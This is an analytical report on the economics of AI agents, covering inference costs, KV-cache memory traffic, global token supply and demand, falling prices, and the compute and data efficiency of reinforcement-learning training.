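Telecoms companies went through a similar boom in the late 1990s. They borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products, much as Broadcom now backs Anthropic's leases. Traffic grew quickly, but not nearly as fast as the builders had assumed. Investment collapsed after 2000, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and most of the new fibre lay unused. The internet kept growing, partly because capacity had become cheap.

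Leftover infrastructure would help AI less than it helped telecoms. The investor Paul Kedrosky points out in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that data centres, unlike fibre, need continual spending on new chips to stay useful. Telecoms companies could also meet years of rising demand with cable they had already laid, whereas AI labs have few idle chips and have relied on several times more compute every year to improve their agents. The buildings and power connections would last, however, so developers could restart by installing new chips in them instead of waiting years for new ones.

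## The cost of running agents

Labs can repay what they borrow for chips only if customers find agents worth what they cost to run. An agent costs much more to run than a chatbot because it calls its model many times for one task and sends more text with each call. If running costs grew faster than the value of the work, deployment could stall because the best agents would be too expensive for most users.

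### Why agents use so much compute

An agent calls the model 20 to 100 times per task, according to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a 2026 conference talk. Each call includes the whole record of the work so far, so on long tasks the total text the model processes grows roughly with the square of the number of calls.

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each call adds 2,000 tokens to the context, of which the model generates 400. By the fiftieth call, the context is 108,000 tokens long and the model has processed 2.95 million input tokens in total. After 100 calls, the total is 10.9 million.

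Providers avoid most of the repeated work by storing the results of reading earlier text, and they charge much less for stored text. For Claude Opus 5, Epoch AI lists prices of $0.50 per million stored tokens, $6.25 per million new tokens and $25 per million tokens the model writes. The table applies these prices to the example.

| | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Taking in stored text again | $1.42 | $5.35 |
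| Reading new text | $0.68 | $1.30 |
| Writing | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Total | $2.60 | $7.65 |

Doubling the number of calls almost triples the cost, mostly because the model processes earlier text again with each call. A user who has eight agents attempt the same task in parallel and keeps the best result pays eight times as much as they would for one.

### Arithmetic and memory traffic

Inference has two stages, prefill and decoding. During prefill, the model processes the whole input at once, computing a key and a value for every token in each layer. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information they take from it. The chips store the keys and values in memory as the KV cache. During decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters and the keys and values for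 the entire context from memory.

Each stage takes about as long as the slower of two processes, doing the arithmetic and moving data between memory and processors. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates the time for both processes for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The rack serves B users at once, each sending 8,000 tokens and receiving 1,000.

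Prefill needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic per user. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching them takes 0.9 milliseconds for the whole group of users. With more than one user, arithmetic takes longer than fetching the parameters and limits the speed of prefill.

Memory traffic determines how long decoding takes. The rack has to fetch the parameters 1,000 times, once per token written, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users share the rack. Fetching each user's KV cache of about 280 megabytes 1,000 times adds half a millisecond per user. The arithmetic also takes about half a millisecond per user, but it has no large fixed component.

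Providers overlap the two stages. While memory traffic holds up one group's decoding, the idle arithmetic units start on the next group's input. The time for one group, in milliseconds, is then

T = max(1.5B, 869 + 0.5B)

where 1.5B is all the arithmetic and 869 + 0.5B is all the memory traffic. With 100 users, memory traffic is the limit, and the rack writes about 109,000 tokens a second. With 869 users the two are equal and the rack writes about 667,000. Adding more users after that produces no more tokens and only makes each user wait longer. Serving many people at once is cheap because they share the cost of fetching the parameters.

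Users cannot share the KV cache in the same way, since each has a different context. At 128,000 tokens, one user's cache takes about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to fetch it for every token they generate. Prefill also takes more computation as inputs get longer, because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, arithmetic becomes the limit at only 130 users.

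An agent that reuses its stored context has little new text to read at each call, so memory traffic matters more for it than for a single request of the same length. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations also fill the chips' fastest memory. Providers then have to move KV caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and fetch them back efficiently.

One remedy is speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so the chips fetch the large model's parameters once for several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed and raises a rack's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Speculative decoding gives no benefit once the chips' arithmetic speed is what limits output.

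### Whether long contexts have to be expensive

In the original Transformer design, comparing every token with all earlier ones makes the arithmetic for those comparisons grow with the square of the context. If that were unavoidable, agents with very long memories would be impractical. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long several models took to produce the first token of an answer to prompts of up to 900,000 tokens. It fitted a curve of the form

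delay = α + βx + γx²

where x is the length of the prompt and γ measures how strongly the delay curves upwards. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had a clear upward curve. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was close to a straight line, and Claude Opus 5 probably was too, though its results were noisier.

| Model | Delay from 10,000 more tokens, at 100,000 | At 1 million | At 10 million (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
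| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.14 seconds | 0.32 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.13 seconds | 0.13 seconds | 0.13 seconds |

The last column is a stress test, since neither model accepts prompts that long. The delays also include time on the network and in queues, and they do not measure the compute used for decoding. The delays do suggest that developers can remove most of the square term. Some open models, for example, use layers whose compute grows only in proportion to length in place of three quarters of the layers that compare all tokens. OpenAI also seems to be reducing the square term, because γ was 59% lower for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol.

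Even when cost rises only linearly with context length, a long context adds to the cost of every call. A request to Opus 5 with 100,000 stored tokens, 1,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 stored tokens, it costs about 48 cents, and a long task may take hundreds of such requests. OpenAI doubles the input price for requests above 272,000 tokens, and Codex by default shortens its context before reaching that length.

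### Supply and demand for tokens

To estimate what the world's chips could serve, Epoch AI corrected its calculation against 111 test runs of a closely related model. In those tests, arithmetic ran at about 65% of its rated speed and memory at 30%, which lowered the estimated output of a rack from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. Epoch AI then scaled this up to the roughly 48,000 Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025. The right-hand column also counts the tokens the model reads.

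| Input for every 1,000 tokens written | Tokens written per second | Tokens read and written per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls fortyfold from the top row to the bottom, mostly because the model has to process 16 times as much input for the same amount of output. The output estimate for long inputs is probably too low for agents, since Epoch AI treated every request as new and agents can reuse stored text. But labs also need some of these chips for research, which leaves fewer for running agents. The racks made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the time.

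Demand is harder to estimate. In the spring of 2026, providers worldwide were processing about 5 billion input and output tokens a second, which the Blackwell chips could easily have handled. Epoch AI also estimated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The upper figure assumes that each engineer spends $300 a day, the reported maximum allowance for some Apple engineers, entirely on a cheap model. Few people use up an allowance like that every day.

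Typical coding requests have about 25,000 tokens of input, and at that length the chips sold by the end of 2025 could have handled even 4 billion tokens a second. There would have been a shortage only if contexts were much longer. The growth rates are more worrying, since Epoch AI estimated that supply was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, demand would overtake supply within five months under the high estimate of demand, or in about three years under the low one.

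Supply has since grown faster than that. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) combined chip sales with a new index of how much inference different chips deliver. It found that capacity for agents' workloads had grown 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power had grown 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. At the new rate, demand would take more than four years to overtake supply under the low estimate, but still about six months under the high one.

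The tenfold figure for demand is the weakest number in the comparison. It comes from counts of all tokens processed at Google and worldwide, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens went through large models. If people move to smaller models, the token count can rise tenfold while the compute used rises much less. Epoch AI also left out improvements in the models, which could reduce demand for compute by letting small models replace large ones, or increase it by attracting new uses.

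Some demand is growing even faster. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, use would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace has to slow soon, but it shows how many tokens experts will use when agents help with their work.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, consider the possibility of a compute surplus. From forecasts of memory shipments for 2025 to 2027, they estimate that chips built with that memory could run enough of today's best agents to match the working hours of 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents at once. If a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, annual revenue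 would have to reach $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion. The leading developers' annual revenue would reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year. Prices would probably fall long before customers spent $2.6 trillion a year. A shortage in 2026 followed by a glut in 2028 is quite possible because labs order chips far in advance.

### Rationing in 2026

Anthropic ran short of compute in the spring of 2026. In late March, some of its heaviest users reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their limits faster at peak times. It also stopped some outside tools, including the agent OpenClaw, from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. A few weeks earlier, the head of its coding agent, Claude Code, had said the company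 had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Meanwhile, OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, as Codex reached four million weekly developers.

Lennart Heim, a compute policy researcher, told the magazine that flat-rate plans suit most internet services because a heavy user costs the provider little more than a light one. With AI, ten times as much use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. Companies could have raised prices until demand fell, but Heim thought they preferred usage limits so that everyone could keep using the product.

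These measures are good evidence that Anthropic was short of compute, but weaker evidence of a general shortage. Heim pointed out that OpenAI had more compute, and that no company can predict exactly how much it will need. By the third quarter Anthropic had rented more compute and was cutting prices, which it would have had little reason to do if it couldn't serve its existing customers. The rationing also did not stop Anthropic from releasing better models.

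### How fast prices fall

The price of a given level of ability kept falling even as some users ran into limits. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell about 13-fold a year. At the start of 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold drop. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, puts the average decline since 2023 at 47% a quarter.

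gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) reports a somewhat slower decline, by a factor of five to ten each year. It draws on an analysis by Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, who used results from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Even if costs fell only fivefold each year, a $1,000 task would cost $40 after two years.

Agents may not get cheaper at the same rate, for two reasons. The five benchmarks do not include long software or office projects, where much of the cost comes from context and repeated attempts. Developers may also train small models on questions like those in well-known tests, so that a cheap model matches an expensive one on the test but not elsewhere. In addition, prices fall for old abilities, not new ones. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, compares this to model-year pricing, in which last year's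 abilities get cheap while the newest stay expensive.

### Whether cost rises with the time horizon

The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether agents complete longer tasks partly because people spend more and more on running them. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he points out that the number of tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold from GPT-2 to the models of late 2025. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they stay as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster than the length, the best agents become less competitive even as their time horizons rise.

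Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. The data come from a METR chart showing how several models' horizons rose with spending per task. Human labor costs about $120 an hour on this chart. o3 cost $40 an hour at its cheapest point and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour at its cheapest point and $13 an hour where its curve began to flatten.

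Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable spending, and that practical use will fall further and further behind it. However, the chart covers only a few models, and METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older, expensive o1. Ord warned that the newer models' true costs might be several times lower.

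The method probably overstates the cost by much more. The budget on METR's chart is the most that an agent may spend on any one task. A larger budget mainly helps with the longest tasks an agent can complete, and those successes raise its 50% horizon. Ord divides a budget large enough for a task of four hours or more by a horizon of under two hours. In METR's records of individual attempts, the median cost when GPT-5 succeeded at tasks of one to two hours was $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies more than $10.

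In the same records, when recent models succeed at tasks near their 50% horizon, the median cost is about 3% of what a person would charge, and that share has not grown as horizons have lengthened. Even if every attempt that costs more than 1/32 of the human price counts as a failure, the horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. These calculations rely on total token counts and public prices, and agents may succeed mostly at tasks that happen to be cheap. Including failed attempts raises the cost noticeably for o1 and o3 but hardly changes it for most other models.

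Larger projects fit the lower estimates. An engineer might need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, the biology toolkit in MirrorCode. At $120 an hour and 40 hours a week, that would cost $9,600 to $81,600. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $251, or 0.3% to 2.6% as much, not counting the cost of finding and fixing the fault that remained.

In another reply to Ord, a participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* raised OpenAI's argument that costs grow exponentially but the value of better models does too. This could be true of work that no person could do in the time available. It doesn't hold for ordinary tasks of the kind METR uses, because an eight-hour task is worth roughly eight times as much as a one-hour task.

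### Repeated attempts

Cheap attempts make it possible to use agents on tasks at which they usually fail, provided that a test can pick out the successes. How far this goes depends on how quickly their chance of success falls on longer tasks. The forum post *Agent economics* argues that there is a sharp limit, which lower prices can barely move. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every additional stretch of length h. A task of length t then takes 2^(t/h) attempts on average, and agents are cheaper than people up to

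t = h × log₂(w/c)

where w is the hourly cost of a person and c that of one attempt. If an attempt costs 3% of the human price, the limit is about five times h. Cutting the agent's price to a tenth raises the limit only to about 8.4 times h, while doubling h doubles it.

The limit is much looser if success rates fall more gradually as tasks get longer. On METR's S-shaped curve with b = 1, a task of length t takes 1 + t/h attempts on average, where h is the 50% horizon. If each attempt costs 3% of the human price, agents would be cheaper than people for tasks up to 32 times as long as the horizon, and a tenfold price cut would extend this to more than 300 times. The limit therefore depends heavily on the shape of the curve, though few people would want to rely on an agent that fails 32 times out of 33. Both calculations also leave out the cost of checking. If a person has to read each failed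 attempt, their wages soon exceed the cost of the tokens.

### Limits on use and limits on progress

High running costs mainly decide who can use the newest agents and for which tasks. A lab that wants to find out whether an agent can do a month-long project has to pay for a few attempts, and it can easily afford thousands of dollars for each. Customers may have to wait until the price falls. If an agent costs k times as much as a person and prices drop 13-fold a year, the wait in years is

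ln(k) / ln(13)

An agent ten times as expensive as a person would match the human price in about 11 months, and one a hundred times as expensive in under two years. Even at Ord's $350 an hour, o3 would have needed about five months to reach $120. If the price of long agent tasks fell only threefold a year, the tenfold gap would take about two years to close. Either way, running costs delay the use of agents but don't stop them from improving.

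Running costs can slow improvement indirectly, because customers and researchers compete for the same chips. Research also involves running agents, which assist researchers and make practice attempts during training. Heim cites reports that about 60% of AI companies' compute goes to research and development. If a lab cut this to 40% to serve more customers, its researchers would lose a third of their compute. With total compute tripling every year, they would regain it in four to five months. A lab would have to keep cutting the research share year after year to cause a lasting slowdown, and it would have little reason to do so unless its customers cared more about cheap access than about better agents.

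## Training agents by trial and error

Extra training compute helps a lab only if the lab has something to train on. Pre-training needs text, and the supply of human-written text grows much more slowly than training compute. Reinforcement learning avoids that shortage because the model generates its own attempts, but the model learns very little from each one. Either the shortage of text or the slow learning could hold agents back, even at a lab with all the chips it wanted.

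### How much text is left

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the supply. After adjusting for quality, availability and some reuse, the group estimated that developers would have 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion usable tokens in 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

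A balanced run splits extra compute between a larger model and more text, so four times the compute needs only about twice the text. If the largest run keeps growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, it will reach the low estimate around the end of 2028 and the high one in late 2034. Villalobos and colleagues, also at Epoch AI, counted only public text written by people and forecast in 2024 that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032.

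The simplest remedy is to reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training a model on the same data about four times worked almost as well as training it on fresh text, though further repeats helped less and less. Epoch AI's range already accounts for some repetition.

Models can also write training data. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess and then taught them to solve puzzles. Some were trained only on the answers, while others were also trained on possible lines of play generated by a model trained on human games. Among the larger models, those trained on the generated lines were more likely to solve a puzzle at least once in 16 attempts.

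Training a model to copy another model's solutions can also do harm. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 and a smaller Qwen model on 40,000 maths solutions from a larger Qwen model. Gemma 3 got worse in all areas outside maths. The smaller Qwen model, whose behaviour was closer to the larger model's, kept more of its other skills and gained a few.

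The third remedy is to learn more from each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, after rebuilding its pre-training methods over nine months, the company can match its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute. If model size and training text shrank by the same factor, the new methods would need about a third as much text. Meta doesn't say how much of the saving came from each, and the comparison is with its own older model.

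A shortage of text therefore seems unlikely to stop progress before 2029. A bigger problem for agents is that the web has few full records of someone working through a long task, including the mistakes, so labs have to create this data.

### From an attempt to an update

To train an agent on the calendar bug from the first section, a lab builds a task environment that contains a copy of the faulty project, the tools the agent may use and a set of tests. The tests give each attempted repair a score of 1 or 0.

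To turn scores into updates, many labs use some version of GRPO, a method from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets the value

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. The update makes the tokens in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, all 16 fail 85% of the time.

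The method's score doesn't show which steps contributed to it. An agent might make a bad edit at step 12, waste an hour on it, undo it and still pass. The update then reinforces the bad edit along with the other steps. Over many attempts these errors in reinforcement average out, because bad edits appear more often in failed attempts, but longer attempts contain more steps whose effects have to be separated.

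*Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents, cites experiments by Hilton and colleagues in which longer tasks changed the constant in the relation between compute and performance but not the exponent. This is mildly reassuring because, if it holds for agents, longer tasks multiply the compute needed for training by some factor, but each further tenfold increase in compute helps as much as before. However, the tasks in those experiments were far simpler than software projects.

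Long attempts also take time that extra chips can't save. The largest experiment in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) updated one model 7,400 times. If each update had to wait for a five-hour attempt, the run would take more than four years. Khatri and colleagues avoided most of the waiting by starting new attempts before others had finished and updating the model in the meantime. Training worked best when the updates could run up to eight steps ahead of the attempts. With five-hour attempts, that would allow an update about every 37 minutes, and the run would take a little over six months.

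Most of the chips in such a run do inference. In the standard set-up of Khatri and colleagues, 64 of 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model. Inference uses chips less fully than training does, so Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning gets 5 to 20% of a chip's rated speed, compared with 15 to 35% for pre-training.

### One bit per attempt

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord tries to measure how little a model learns this way by comparing the information available from each token. Late in pre-training, the next token of a text gives the model about 3 bits of information that it could not have predicted. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

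A pass-or-fail score gives at most one bit for a whole attempt. If the chance of success is p, the expected information in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This equals 1 when p is 50% and falls towards zero as the result becomes predictable. Ord treats 10,000 tokens as typical of the maths problems used to train early reasoning models, and guesses that o3 needed about a million output tokens for tasks that take people an hour and a half.

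| Source of information | Tokens per attempt | Chance of success | Bits per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, late in pre-training | – | – | 3,000,000 |
| Maths problem | 10,000 | 50% | 100 |
| Task of an hour and a half | 1,000,000 | 50% | 1 |
| Task of an hour and a half | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.47 |
| Task of an hour and a half | 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.08 |

At the same rate of token use, a 40-hour task would give one bit per 27 million tokens. Ord cites the software developer Steve Newman, who pointed out that an agent training on month-long projects would learn only one bit a month.

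Partial credit adds only a little information. MirrorCode's gotree task has 2,001 tests, so a score that counts the tests passed can take 2,002 values and carries at most 11 bits. Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of those bits.

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much of what pre-training teaches is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, whereas success at the task is what the developer cares about. A few bits can also make a large difference if the model already knows a lot. If pre-training has given it a thousand ways to approach a bug, picking the best one takes only about ten bits.

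Ord's own explanation for the success of reinforcement learning is that it teaches narrow skills very well and broad ones badly. Pre-training on a vast range of human writing gave GPT-3 and GPT-4 abilities that surprised even their developers, and Ord expects fewer such surprises from now on. The evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of reinforcement learning carry over to other tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other worse. Meta reports that its much larger Muse Spark model improved smoothly on tasks it had not seen in training.

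### Ord's estimate of the returns

A second essay, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimates how much extra compute improves a model's performance. Its main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on a mathematics competition. Letting the model think 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 roughly fits this.

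Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the one before. Ord estimates that matching one generation's gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute, while other researchers estimate that it would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute.

Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first because labs had used so little of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero spent only 3.75% as much compute on it as on pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. If r is the ratio of the two, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total training bill by

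(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

When reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total training cost by 9%. At 10%, the same increase raises the cost by 82%, and when the two use equal compute, it multiplies the cost by 5.5. xAI indicated that Grok 4 had reached equal compute in July 2025, and in October Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far off. He expected at most one more cheap jump.

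Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra inference often helps more than extra reinforcement learning, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of its charts and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Better methods can also make the slope much steeper. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, performance improved more than twice as fast with the best recipe as with plain GRPO.

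Epoch AI also gives an example of models reaching the same result with less thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score in December. The drop suggests that better training does more than teach models to think for longer.

### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues provide much better data than OpenAI's charts, though for smaller models. They used more than 400,000 hours of time on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and tested the model on them after every 100 updates. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

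R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the success rate after C units of compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For the largest run, the fit gave a ceiling of 64.5% and a B of 1.7. With that B, the model makes 91% of the possible gain by four times C_mid and 98% by ten times, so even a thousandfold increase in compute after that can add at most the remaining 2%.

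Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of that run, and it closely matched the next 50,000. A power law is the usual form for pre-training, but one fitted to the same data wrongly implied that the model would eventually solve every problem.

The ceiling depended on the training setup. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Updating on more problems at once and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, but both slowed early progress. A bigger model helped most. Llama 4 Scout overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Several other choices that researchers argue about mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling.

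A ceiling in this sense is therefore specific to one model, method and set of problems, and a lab can raise it by changing any of them. The experiments used single questions rather than long tasks with tools, and Khatri and colleagues leave agents to future work.

Later studies have found the shape of the curve harder to determine. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, then trained for nearly twice as long to see which predicted better. Results for a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while those for a model trained on maths and code curved towards a ceiling. Predictions for coding and planning were unreliable in both cases. Meta's charts for Muse Spark show a straight line, but they may end before the curve bends. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) notes the basic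 difficulty that a model's training data are its own attempts, which change as it learns.

### Why pre-training still matters

The clearest evidence on how pre-training and reinforcement learning combine comes from chess. Shen and colleagues pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, and tried 36 ways of dividing training between the two methods. Models that had learned to predict human moves better also played better after the same amount of reinforcement learning. Models pre-trained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. A 1-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern in maths.

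As compute budgets grew, the best share to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. Models this small are a poor guide to the right percentages for a frontier lab, but the trend suggests that labs were right to shift compute towards reinforcement learning. The experiments also suggest that a shortage of text would both weaken the initial model and reduce what it gains from later training.

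Some evidence of the same kind exists for agents. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trained models of three sizes to plan trips with tools. Going from 3 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 percentage points under one scoring scheme and 7.1 under another. The underlying model was a major bottleneck, but the scoring scheme affected how much a larger model helped.

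### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models anything new. If it only makes models more likely to succeed at tasks they could already do occasionally, then pre-training limits what agents can learn.

The usual test compares a model before and after training when it has many attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

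1 − (1 − p)^N

where p is the chance of success on one. Suppose a model solves one problem 40% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 20% to 45%. But with 1,024 attempts the untrained model almost certainly solves both problems, and the trained one only ever solves the first.

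Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. Cheng, Huang and colleagues often found it too, especially in maths, but they also found the opposite. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, training on maths raised a Qwen model's success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 attempts.

They also compared how the Qwen model solved 240 problems before and after training. The average number of approaches it used per problem fell from 3.2 to 2.7. But 13% of its solutions after training used an approach that had not appeared in 16 earlier attempts at the same problem. Some of these approaches may be new, and others may have been too rare before training to show up in 16 attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified model of training, shifting the odds among existing strategies is enough to widen or narrow the range of problems solved. Counting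 solved problems therefore can't settle the dispute.

A chess position has few legal moves, so Shen and colleagues could calculate how likely the model was to play each one. On easy puzzles, training mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. The models learned to consider more moves without looking further ahead, and they still struggled with sequences of more than five moves.

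Whether training teaches an agent a new skill or only makes it succeed more often at an old one matters less to users than it seems. Either way, an agent that goes from succeeding once in a thousand attempts to succeeding half the time is no longer useless for most work. The distinction matters more for a stall, because training that only raises success rates stops helping once the model reliably does everything it could once do by luck. The experiments suggest that this point is further away on hard problems than on easy ones, but they don't show how much further.

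### Was it a one-time gain?

Some forecasters who saw time horizons grow faster in 2024 and 2025 expected the faster growth to fade in 2026 or 2027. Suppose a lab's training compute grows fourfold a year while the share used for reinforcement learning rises from 1% to 50% in two years. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 800-fold over those two years, or about 28-fold a year. Once the share stops rising, that compute can grow only fourfold a year, which cuts the number of times it doubles each year by almost 60%.

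By the middle of 2026, much of that shift had probably happened. In February, Scale AI, which supplies training data to several large developers, said that reinforcement learning had become most of its work (Kantrowitz, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026). The coding company Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than on pre-training it, according to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not published the share of training compute they use for reinforcement learning, so they may have had more room left to increase it than Cursor or xAI.

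The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. The time horizon reported that September, about 40 hours, was eleven times as long as the one GPT-5 had reached 13 months earlier.

This elevenfold gain is hard to explain with reinforcement-learning compute alone. Ord thinks GPT-5 used about ten times as much of it as o3, and GPT-5's horizon was about 1.8 times as long. At that rate, an elevenfold gain would take about four more tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute. No lab could have scaled up that much in 13 months. Even if total training compute grew fivefold and the share for reinforcement learning rose from 10% to 100%, reinforcement-learning compute would grow only 50-fold.

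Either the returns are much better than Ord estimated, or most of the progress came from other sources, such as stronger pre-trained models, better training tasks or AI's help with research. The 40-hour figure is second-hand and comes from newer tasks, but even half that horizon would need about three such steps, or a thousandfold increase. Ord and the forecasters may well have been right that cheap growth in reinforcement learning was ending, but like those who saw pre-training slow in 2024, they seem to have underestimated what else could improve. A slowdown in 2027 is still possible, particularly if some of the gains of 2026 also came from changes that labs can make only once.

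### The supply of tasks

Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage of text but requires task environments. The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on these environments in the year from September 2025, according to Barber and Denain in an Epoch AI newsletter. Meta said it trained its August 2026 model update on a wider range of environments and used much more compute on coding tasks (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*).

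Labs need a steady supply of new tasks because more of their old ones become too easy as agents improve. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes, and the training recipe of Khatri and colleagues permanently drops any problem that the model has solved at least 90% of the time.

More attempts at the same problems can only partly substitute for new ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 chip-hours to study how best to divide compute between attempts per problem, problems at once and updates. With more compute, it was better to make more attempts per problem, but only up to a point. In one set of experiments, 512 attempts remained the best choice even when they tried as many as 2,048. They expected this limit with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, because more attempts can't make up for a lack of new problems.

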